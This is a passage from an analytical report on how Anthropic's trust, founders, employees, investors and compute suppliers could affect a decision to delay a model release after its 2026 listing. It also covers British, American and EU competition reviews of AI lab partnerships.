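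None of these calculations includes an investor. A partner that wanted a particular release would have to persuade four directors, and none of them needs the partner's votes to stay on the board.

### Who can end the trust

A trust can protect a safety decision from shareholders only if shareholders cannot easily abolish it. Anthropic's first design left them a way to do so. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to amend the arrangement:

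- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The third route was "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The supermajority it required would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

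By late 2025 the charter gave stockholders two ways to override the trust. The first required the agreement of holders of 85% of the voting stock. The second required the agreement of holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first series of preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they had no part in either route. If the seven founders had equal holdings, any two of them could have blocked the second route, because the other five would have held only 71% of the founders' shares.

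The charter that loops examined in October 2026 contained no such override. It let the trust's stock become ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. Loops therefore concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the trust since the listing. The founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself, so the trust's survival also depends on how employees vote. Outside investors cannot take the employees' place in that vote, because Class E stock goes only to employees.

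Under Delaware law, a class of stock generally gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust is the only holder of Class T, so it could block an ordinary amendment that took away its right to elect directors. A merger might get around this protection, but the board would have to approve it first, and the trust elects most of the board.

Class N holders also get a separate vote if an amendment would harm rights particular to their class. They would probably not get a vote on ending the trust, because that would change who elects four directors but nothing about Class N shares. Delaware's courts read the rule narrowly. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled against holders of nonvoting stock in Snap and Fox who had demanded a vote on an amendment shielding officers from certain lawsuits. The court held that the right to sue those officers was not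 a special right of their class.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that Class T stock disappears or passes to someone outside the trust. KSL reports that Anthropic says these provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors elected by a new holder would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions require only an informed balance between profit and other interests, so a holder with no commitment to the mission could elect directors who put much more weight on profit.

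### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

People disagree about whether investors should have the power to end a trust. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised OpenAI's 2023 board, and his co-author Reiter argue in a 2026 paper that this power makes a trust workable, and they use an ice cream company as a cautionary example.

Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000. Ben & Jerry's was known for political activism, and the merger agreement gave it an independent board to protect its social mission and brand, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. Unilever could not simply replace the independent directors when it disagreed with them.

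In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. The decision brought a political backlash against Unilever, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments, according to Fortune (2026). Fried told Fortune that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the damage to Unilever. Fried called the structure "an ill-considered arrangement" and had assumed nobody would repeat it. OpenAI then put a nonprofit board in charge of a business whose investors couldn't remove board members.

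Unilever did find other ways to act. In 2022 it sold the brand's Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The independent board sued, and the two sides settled. In December 2025 Magnum, the ice cream group that Unilever had spun off, introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair.

Both cases support the view that owners who cannot remove a guardian will look for a way around it. Unilever sold the part of the business in dispute. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, which helped to bring Altman back and force directors off the board. A vote to end a trust is more orderly than either. Trustees who know that such a vote is possible might also explain their decisions before they impose a large cost, and investors may be more willing to invest in a company with a guardian if they can remove one that proves disastrous.

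The financial harm at Ben & Jerry's was smaller than it sounds. The states sold their shares to other investors, which took no money out of Unilever, and $1 billion was less than 1% of the group's market value. An AI lab's board could cost shareholders far more by withholding the main product for a year. That makes investors' wish for a way out more understandable, but it also increases the downside of giving them one.

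### A trust that shareholders can abolish

Critics of the original design thought its main defect was investors' power over the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. In 2024, a follow-up titled *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported the voting thresholds in the charter. It said the lack of anything worse was slightly reassuring, but that all the earlier concerns still stood in some form.

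A simple example shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose shareholders would lose 10 units of value by ending the trust, because they would have to assemble the votes and the company would lose staff and some of its reputation. They will then accept a delay imposed by the trust's directors if it loses them 6 units, but will end the trust if it loses them 40. The trust can therefore protect safety decisions that lose shareholders up to 10 units. A higher voting threshold raises this limit, and there is no limit if nobody can end the trust.

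Fried and Reiter see the existence of a limit as an advantage. But Anthropic created the trust for decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic", and those are likely to be the most expensive ones. A trust with a low limit would work for small disputes but fail in the large one it was created for. Trustees can be wrong, however, and an expensive delay isn't necessarily wise.

Opponents of the old arrangement also worried that an activist investor could buy enough stock to reach the supermajority, end the trust, install managers who cared only about earnings and sell when the share price rose. One proposal was to count votes by the square root of each holding, giving an investor with 100 times as many shares only ten times as many votes. But an investor could get around that rule by splitting its shares among 100 companies.

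The new structure blocks an activist investor more simply. Someone who bought every Class A share on the market would still face the founders' 50.1%, and would also need the employees' votes to overrule the trust. The critics have therefore got most of what they wanted on outside investors.

For the same reason, Anthropic no longer fits Fried and Reiter's model well. Insiders hold the power to end the trust. Outside shareholders who thought the trustees were ruining the company could only sell their shares or try to persuade the founders and employees to act. Investors still paid about $93.5 billion for Class A shares on these terms, so they evidently didn't consider a removal right of their own essential, though they may have trusted the founders to protect the stock's value.

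The people the trust oversees are now a bigger threat to its power than investors are. If the directors chosen by the trust blocked a release that Dario Amodei wanted, the founders could try to overrule the trust, and the result would depend on which side Anthropic's staff took. Employees who own shares would have a financial reason to support the release. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. But the employees who run Anthropic's safety tests might be harder to win over if their results had led the directors to block the model.

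## Anthropic's chip and cloud suppliers as shareholders

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes in an ordinary election of directors. Any influence they have over a decision to delay a model probably comes from their contracts to supply computing power, provide money and resell Claude. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus along with its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but large parts of the agreements were blacked out.

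### Stakes after the listing

At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% stake about $147 billion, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

Some of Google's shares came from a $26 billion private sale that Anthropic held alongside its public offering. Seven companies bought nonvoting stock in that sale at the public offering price. The share counts below are from the final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

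| Buyer | Paid | Shares | What it makes or supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Cloud capacity and its own AI chips, called TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | AI chips, called GPUs |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | AI chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Leased AI chips, and loans to pay the rent |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Memory chips |
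| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud capacity |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Chip manufacturing, through TSMC |

Together the seven bought 2.4% of the company, and each bought less than 1%. Even with voting rights, these shares alone would have given them very little power. Most of Google's 13.4% comes from shares it already held.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Adding it Up* that the prospectus's sections on principal holders and related parties leave out Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest suppliers, because those sections are based on voting stock. Anyone searching the prospectus for influential owners could easily miss them.

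### Why Amazon owns more than its 12% cap

Two of the suppliers have ownership caps, 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Google's 13.4% stake is below its cap, but Amazon's 14.6% stake seems to exceed its cap.

Amazon's cap limits how many of its convertible notes can turn into shares. Amazon held notes with a face value of $6.2 billion, which convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. Anthropic issued 293 million of those shares at the listing. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares stay outstanding, and Amazon can convert as many as the cap allows at the end of each quarter. When the notes mature, Anthropic repays any that remain in cash.

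The two percentages probably use different share counts. Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the listing, and Amazon's 1.936 billion shares are 14.6% of that. Including employees' stock options and other shares that Anthropic may have to issue later brings the total to 18.14 billion, and Amazon's shares are 10.7% of that.

The prospectus figures also suggest that the cap can't be based on outstanding shares alone. Without the converted notes, Amazon would have had 1.644 billion shares, or 12.4% of the outstanding stock. That is already over the 12% limit, so no notes could have converted. If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, its 1.936 billion shares were 12% of the share count used for the cap. That count would be about 16.1 billion, which is between the two published counts.

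The cap on Amazon's ownership is a weak restraint because Amazon could have waived it for the listing, though it chose not to. Without the cap, Amazon would have owned 23.6% of Anthropic. Its financial interest is already close to that size because its unconverted notes rise and fall in value with Anthropic's share price.

### What a six-month delay would trigger

Suppose Anthropic finishes a major model in December 2026, finds a serious safety problem and withholds the model until June 2027. The table shows what would happen under four suppliers' financing terms.

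| Supplier | Money still available | What it depends on | Direct effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Conditions that include revenue targets | Possible loss or postponement |
| Amazon | $15.0 billion before the listing | Computing capacity delivered | None |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips delivered and put into use | None |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | Rent due on leased chips | None, but Anthropic might borrow more |

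In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). The filed agreement lets Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, but the targets are among the redactions that Rijo lists.

Missing a revenue target could cost Anthropic far more than the lost sales. Suppose it needed $25 billion in quarterly revenue and expected $26 billion with the new model and $24 billion without it. Delaying the model would reduce sales by $2 billion and hold up $10 billion of funding. If Anthropic expected $40 billion in revenue, the same delay would not affect the funding. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth without seeing the targets.

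Google's leverage shrank at the listing. Zinner explains that $20 billion of the conditional funding was still available before the private sale, and that Google's $10 billion purchase counted towards it. Anthropic now has that $10 billion whatever happens to its revenue. The $10 billion that is still conditional is about 9% of the $117 billion Anthropic expects to keep from the offering and the private sale.

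Amazon's funding depends on how much capacity it delivers, measured in units that are also redacted. Withholding a model wouldn't stop Amazon from installing chips, so the delay wouldn't by itself affect the funding. But if Anthropic asked for slower deliveries to save money, it would probably receive Amazon's money more slowly too. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, puts the unused funding at $15.0 billion and reports that the facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the listing was such an event, Anthropic has until May 2029 to use the funding, and a six-month delay would matter little.

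AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips reached milestones for delivery and use. It paid the first half, $2.5 billion, in the private sale. If Anthropic withheld a model, it could still install AMD's chips and use them for other work, including safety tests, so only a decision to slow construction would put the second half at risk.

Broadcom's arrangement is more unusual because it lets Anthropic rent Broadcom's chips on credit. When rent is due, Anthropic can issue a note to Broadcom instead of paying cash, up to a total of $42 billion. Each note carries 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during the contract's "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt every quarter.

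The rent comes to about $125.2 billion over five years, or about $6.3 billion a quarter if Anthropic pays it evenly. A six-month delay would cover two quarters. If Anthropic paid both with notes and repaid them five years later, it would owe

$12.5 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $19.5 billion

At 13%, the debt would grow to about $23.7 billion. A delay would trigger the higher rate only if it led to a breach, for example because Anthropic ran short of cash and missed a payment.

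The notes might make a delay easier, because they let Anthropic postpone a large bill while its revenue is low. If the rent were spread evenly, $42 billion would cover about 20 months. Deliveries begin only in 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), so the bills in the first half of that year may be much smaller than this example assumes.

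Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the cloud capacity. It also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. A late Amazon data centre would therefore postpone Anthropic's payments, but a delay to one of Anthropic's own models would not.

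None of these terms shows that a supplier has pressured Anthropic over a model because, as Zinner also cautions, having a contractual right is not evidence of using it. Suppliers also don't need such a right to raise a concern. According to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised one in 2026.

### Pressure from the bills themselves

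As at OpenAI, fixed payments put pressure on Anthropic even if no supplier makes a threat.

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. At that pace, the $117 billion from the listing would cover about 20 months of payments, even if Anthropic earned nothing.

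In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. If a six-month delay reduced revenue by a fifth, Anthropic would lose about $6.8 billion in revenue, which is less than 6% of what it kept from the listing. It could cover that loss without help from its suppliers.

A larger risk is that the delay slows Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that revenue over the four quarters after September would total $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace, but $81.7 billion if growth continued to slow. The payments due in that year would take 37% of revenue in the first case and 87% in the second.

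On the slow path, Anthropic would have $11 billion left for salaries and all other costs. Excluding a large non-cash donation charge, those costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $23 billion a year. Anthropic would therefore be about $12 billion short over the year, and the money from the listing could cover nearly ten times that amount.

In its first year as a public company, Anthropic could probably afford a long delay. A delay would be harder to afford after September 2027, when it has about $616 billion of commitments still to pay. That figure excludes about $213.8 billion that may never fall due, because Anthropic or the supplier can cancel the commitments or because they depend on conditions such as a supplier's ability to borrow. Anthropic can pay the $616 billion only if its revenue grows a lot or investors keep providing money.

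Managers considering a safety delay in 2028 might worry about paying Anthropic's suppliers. The founders' and the trust's votes protect directors from shareholders, but they don't reduce what Anthropic owes. Suppliers could help by letting Anthropic pay later, and those that own a lot of its stock would have a reason to agree.

Anthropic may also be able to raise money elsewhere. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of computing power at leading labs. If that is right, one supplier's refusal to invest would be less of a threat. Lenders may still charge more or demand stricter terms if a company has just delayed its main product.

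### How hard each supplier would be to replace

The next table compares four suppliers by how much capacity they have agreed to provide, how much Anthropic has agreed to pay them, and how important Anthropic is to them. The capacity figures are from Anthropic (2026), except the Colossus 1 figure, which is from Anthropic's announcement of the SpaceX deal.

| Supplier | New capacity announced | Commitment | Average per year | Yearly value as a share of supplier's revenue |
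|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 gigawatts, with Broadcom | At least $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion | 4% |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | At least $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion | 1.5% |
| Broadcom | 5 gigawatts, with Google | About $125.2 billion | $25.0 billion | 39% |
| SpaceX | Over 0.3 gigawatts at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | Up to $120.5 billion | $37.2 billion at full delivery | 63% |

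In the long run, Anthropic will depend most on Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing capacity. Amazon is also its main cloud provider and training partner. But the three companies will take years to deliver all of that capacity, and in the meantime Anthropic relies heavily on SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the rival Grok models.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter, about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't name the provider. SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount from its largest customer that quarter, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. If so, SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's computing costs but less than half of its capacity, because short-term computing is more expensive.

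Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which makes it easier to shift some work if one supplier cuts back. Moving a model between chip types still takes time, because engineers have to adapt the software that runs it and check that it behaves the same way on the new chips. Even similar chips can be hard to combine. SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

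Finding spare chips may take longer than adapting the software. Broadcom's first deliveries under the new lease are due in 2027, and some of Anthropic's other suppliers have yet to secure loans or buildings. A lab that lost a large data centre in spring 2027 might have software ready for several kinds of chip but no spare chips to run it on.

Anthropic also depends on its cloud providers for sales. In 2023 sales of Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but between January and September 2026 their share was about 44%. The providers keep a fee on these sales, so they lose income if a popular model is released late. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that, because these partners are also its investors and competitors, it has conflicts of interest with them that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

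The last column of the table shows how much the suppliers depend on Anthropic in turn. Losing all of Anthropic's payments would barely affect Amazon's revenue but would hurt Broadcom much more. Broadcom has also promised to support the resale value of the chips that a new $63 billion financing vehicle will buy and lease to Anthropic, so it could lose more money if Anthropic stopped paying. Both companies would have good reason to help Anthropic through a difficult year, Amazon because it is a shareholder and Broadcom because it needs Anthropic to keep paying.

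### Would SpaceX carry out a threat?

SpaceX seems the supplier best placed to make a credible threat. It competes with Anthropic, it didn't buy in the private sale, and either company can end their contracts with 90 days' notice.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the companies' two agreements can't be cancelled until fixed periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore take back the first part of its capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May.

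What leaving would cost SpaceX depends on how quickly it could find another customer. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all of the capacity. If SpaceX found someone to pay the same rent during the 90 days, it would lose nothing. If the computers stood idle for two months and the next customer paid 10% less for two years, it would lose

2 × $3.1 billion + 24 × $0.31 billion ≈ $13.6 billion

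SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models, because advanced computing power was scarce. But it said this while arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic and that it therefore didn't have to publish the contracts. The technical problems at Colossus 1 suggest that SpaceX would find it harder to use all of the capacity itself than it implied. Anthropic also pays significantly more for short-term capacity than for comparable capacity under its longer contracts, so a new customer might well insist on a lower price.

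SpaceX would probably gain little from forcing Anthropic to release a model early, because it sells a competing product and benefits when a strong Claude model stays off the market. It has more reason to demand a higher rent or to use its position to hold back a Claude model. The 90 days' notice also makes the threat of little use in a dispute over one release, which might be settled within weeks.

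A demand for more money could work, especially in 2027. SpaceX can start giving notice in January, but nearly all of Anthropic's $213.8 billion of conditional or cancellable capacity is due after September. If SpaceX left in the spring, Anthropic could go months without a replacement. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. If this is even partly true, some of the planned replacements may arrive late or not at all.

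Anthropic can cancel too, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX contracts first because they are so expensive. If a six-month delay began in December, cancelling could reduce Anthropic's costs from April. The same clause would help Anthropic pay for the delay, provided it could manage with less computing power.

Amazon's position is nearly the reverse of SpaceX's. Including its unconverted notes, Amazon has an interest in about 3.48 billion Anthropic shares, worth $289 billion at the offering price. A cutoff that reduced Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost Amazon $29 billion, more than two and a half years of Anthropic's minimum payments to it. Amazon's large stake therefore makes an open threat to cut Anthropic off less believable.

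Amazon could do something less drastic than cutting Anthropic off, such as giving other customers priority when chips are scarce. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may favour their own needs or those of competitors they have invested in, and Amazon also owns part of OpenAI. A gradual slowdown would hurt Amazon much less than a cutoff, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from an ordinary construction delay.

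## How competition authorities judged these partnerships

Competition authorities can demand a company's internal emails and strategy papers, while outsiders usually have to judge investors' influence from published contracts, court exhibits and leaks. Between 2023 and 2025, British and American officials used this power to examine OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon. Their findings are more independent than the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. However, both authorities removed confidential details before publishing, often from the most interesting parts of the evidence.

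### Three levels of control in British law

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger only if the deal brings two businesses under common ownership or control. The CMA's merger guidance distinguishes three levels of control.

A controlling interest generally means more than half of a company's votes.

De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without holding a majority of its votes. An investor has this control if it regularly casts more than half of the votes at shareholder meetings because many other shareholders stay away. It might also have control if managers follow its expert advice much more than its stake justifies.

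Material influence is the lowest level. It means an investor can affect the company's commercial policy but can't determine it. Commercial policy includes the budget, major investments, strategic direction and the appointment of senior managers. The CMA only has to show that the investor could use its influence, not that it ever has.

To test for material influence, the CMA starts with votes. In a British company, more than 25% is generally enough to block a special resolution, which some major decisions require. A smaller stake may be enough if turnout is low. If a fraction t of the other shares vote, a holder with a stake w can block the resolution alone when

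w > t / (3 + t)

A shareholder needs more than 25% of the voting shares to block a special resolution if all the other shares vote, but 17% is enough if only 60% of the other shares vote. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has rarely found material influence below 15%, and the right to appoint one director or board observer is unlikely to establish it alone.

The CMA also looks at dependence. A supplier may have material influence if a company can't easily buy an important input elsewhere and the supplier could threaten to withdraw that input over a policy it dislikes. Dependence counts only if it lets the supplier affect strategic decisions. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. Internal documents are probably the best place to look for evidence of this.

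De facto control roughly corresponds to the strongest claim about investors in AI labs, that they can overrule the directors. Material influence covers the weaker claims that investors can veto some decisions, impose costs on a lab, or influence directors who anticipate their reactions.

### Four cases and their results

The CMA first applied these tests to an AI lab in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Mistral, a French lab, had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. The CMA asked whether the cloud contract locked Mistral in or restricted how it could sell its technology. It found no material influence, because Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and didn't need Microsoft's consent for its decisions.

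The CMA closed all four of its cases about labs and their partners without a full merger investigation, but for different reasons.

| Partnership | Decision | Finding on influence | Reason for closing the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | No control at any level |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | None | Business in Britain too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | No control at any level |
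| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence, but not de facto control | No rise to a higher level of control |

News reports that Britain "cleared" a partnership can refer to almost opposite findings. The CMA found that Google lacked even the lowest level of control over Anthropic. It found that Microsoft did have a lot of influence over OpenAI, but had held it for too long for the partnership to qualify for merger review.

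### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft told the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. By the time the CMA investigated, it was too late to review the 2019 change, so it could only consider whether Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control.

OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it changed its account. It described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used this leverage. By then OpenAI probably wanted looser terms from Microsoft, which gave it a reason to stress its partner's power. But the CMA also reviewed internal documents itself, and they supported much of OpenAI's account.

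A list of an investor's vetoes can understate its control. On governance, the CMA found that Microsoft had few formal rights but had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. OpenAI also complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use a right over the planned restructuring to gain influence elsewhere. The CMA classed this right as an ordinary financial protection for investors, but it considered the way Microsoft may have used it consistent with a high degree of influence.

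Microsoft could use computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI. According to the CMA's decision, Microsoft had done something that affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA redacted what Microsoft had done.

The licence gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI's partnerships with other companies. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a planned collaboration with another software company, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The other company seems to have built its product with OpenAI's publicly available service instead. When Apple proposed adding ChatGPT to its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal. Microsoft's attitude mattered in both cases, which is a sign of influence even though only one deal fell through.

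The CMA still concluded that Microsoft couldn't determine OpenAI's policy. New investors and a $4.4 billion credit line from banks had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's money. OpenAI had also bought computing power from other suppliers and launched products that competed with Microsoft's.

This conclusion applied to Microsoft's position in March 2025. The CMA gave particular weight to changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had announced the most important change only six weeks earlier. The decision doesn't establish whether Microsoft would have passed the test for de facto control in 2023, when OpenAI had no other cloud supplier.

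The CMA examined the events of November 2023 and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It found that the board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and that Microsoft barely communicated with the directors afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part. The 2026 trial evidence supports much the same account. The CMA also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors was "not decisive", but it blacked out the explanation.

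Critics quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* argued that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth may have shaped the result. TechRadar also noted that the decision came a day after the formal inquiry began, though the CMA had by then been investigating for 15 months. The CMA itself acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so political pressure could have affected its judgment. But the decision is unflattering to Microsoft, and the CMA would have had little reason to invent its findings about influence to please a government that wanted the case closed.

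### Google and Anthropic

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) examined Google's nonvoting shares, convertible notes, cloud contract and agreement to sell Claude to its own customers. It also examined a private side letter, first signed in October 2022, that let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues". Public announcements about the partnership did not mention the letter, and the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, during its separate inquiry into Amazon.

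Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director, and as far as Anthropic knew, none of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees was a current or former Google employee. Consultation rights can in principle give an investor material influence, but the CMA thought Google's were unlikely to because other investors had the same or similar rights and might give conflicting advice. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

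Anthropic also seemed to have avoided depending on one company. Amazon was its main cloud provider, it sold Claude through several channels, and it kept raising money from a range of investors. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters.

The CMA also searched a large volume of internal documents for any other way in which Google might influence Anthropic, and found none. This is better evidence than the absence of a vote or veto, because the search could have turned up informal pressure. But the search covered only the documents the CMA received, all from before the end of 2024.

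### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon had a stronger position than Google in 2024. It was Anthropic's main cloud provider and had invested $4 billion through notes convertible into nonvoting shares. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's management and had a right to raise concerns with the company about significant business issues.

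Amazon denied having material influence over Anthropic, and the CMA never decided whether that was true. Anthropic's annual sales in Britain were below the £70 million threshold that applied at the time, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies together supplied at least 25% of the British market. The CMA could not review the partnership unless one of these two tests was met, however much influence Amazon had.

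The case is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence. It also leaves a gap in the Google decision, which relied partly on Amazon's role as Anthropic's main supplier. That role made Anthropic less dependent on Google but may have made it more dependent on Amazon.

### The American study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnerships but didn't try to decide who controlled the labs. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions and hand over documents, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report uses company documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

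The staff presented the report as their own views, not necessarily those of the commissioners, and said it was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They also combined or anonymised much of the evidence, so readers often can't tell which partnership a finding describes.

According to the FTC staff, the partnerships gave the cloud companies consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees", and in some cases possible influence through board seats. According to the CMA's decisions, Google had no right to a board seat, while Microsoft once had a right to appoint an OpenAI director, which it never used, and later had a nonvoting observer. The FTC staff's reference to board seats may therefore concern Microsoft, although the CMA blacked out some of Amazon's rights.

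The partnerships also required the labs to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it could reduce an investor's potential loss. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends $6 billion of it on that company's cloud, and the service costs $4 billion to provide. The investor has then spent $8 billion overall, and the lab has become more dependent on that supplier.

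The cloud companies received a lot of confidential information in return, including details of the labs' models and development methods, joint plans for new chips, finances, and customers' usage. Some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. One cloud company described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future computing needs, according to an FTC blog post about the study. According to another document, a partnership would teach the cloud company how to refine AI models sooner than if it waited for its own to mature.

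An investor with this information may learn that a model is nearly ready and so notice a delay before the public does. Safety test results aren't among the staff's main examples of shared information, but engineers working inside a lab might well hear about a failed test.

The study also quotes an internal document in which an employee complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who paid heavily discounted prices. The staff warned that a cloud company might consider limiting capacity for its own partners as well as for other labs, but they didn't report that any company had done so to change a lab's decision.

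### The European Union's higher threshold

European Union officials also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that they saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. EU merger law requires "decisive influence", a higher standard than Britain's material influence. The two authorities' conclusions are compatible because Microsoft could have had considerable influence over OpenAI without meeting the European test.

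### Commercial influence and safety decisions

The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft could withhold OpenAI's models from competitors, so it had no particular reason to look for pressure to release an unsafe model. The examples in its decision concern funding, computing power and business deals. None involves a disputed safety test, but this is weak evidence that no such dispute took place.

Commercial policy and safety decisions overlap, however. Withholding a finished model affects what a lab sells, and the choice of a chief executive affects both its business and its safety. An investor with a high degree of influence over commercial policy could probably have its views considered on either decision. But influence can vary greatly by subject. OpenAI told the CMA early on that it alone chose which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products.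 Although OpenAI later changed its account of Microsoft's influence, the CMA also found that OpenAI developed models independently.

In the CMA's summary of the licence, a sentence that may bear directly on safety is blacked out after the words "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models". It may describe a ban on publishing models for anyone to download, which OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft seems to have relaxed.

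The partnerships also changed after these decisions. Since March 2025, Microsoft has given up its remaining cloud exclusivity and its right of first refusal on new capacity, so the CMA's findings probably overstate Microsoft's current power over OpenAI's computing. Google's financial ties to Anthropic have grown. FTC staff put Google's total investment at $2.55 billion, about a quarter of what Google paid for Anthropic shares in November 2026 alone. Google's revenue targets could matter under the CMA's test for financial dependence, though the cash from Anthropic's listing makes dependence less likely.

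### Could the CMA look again?

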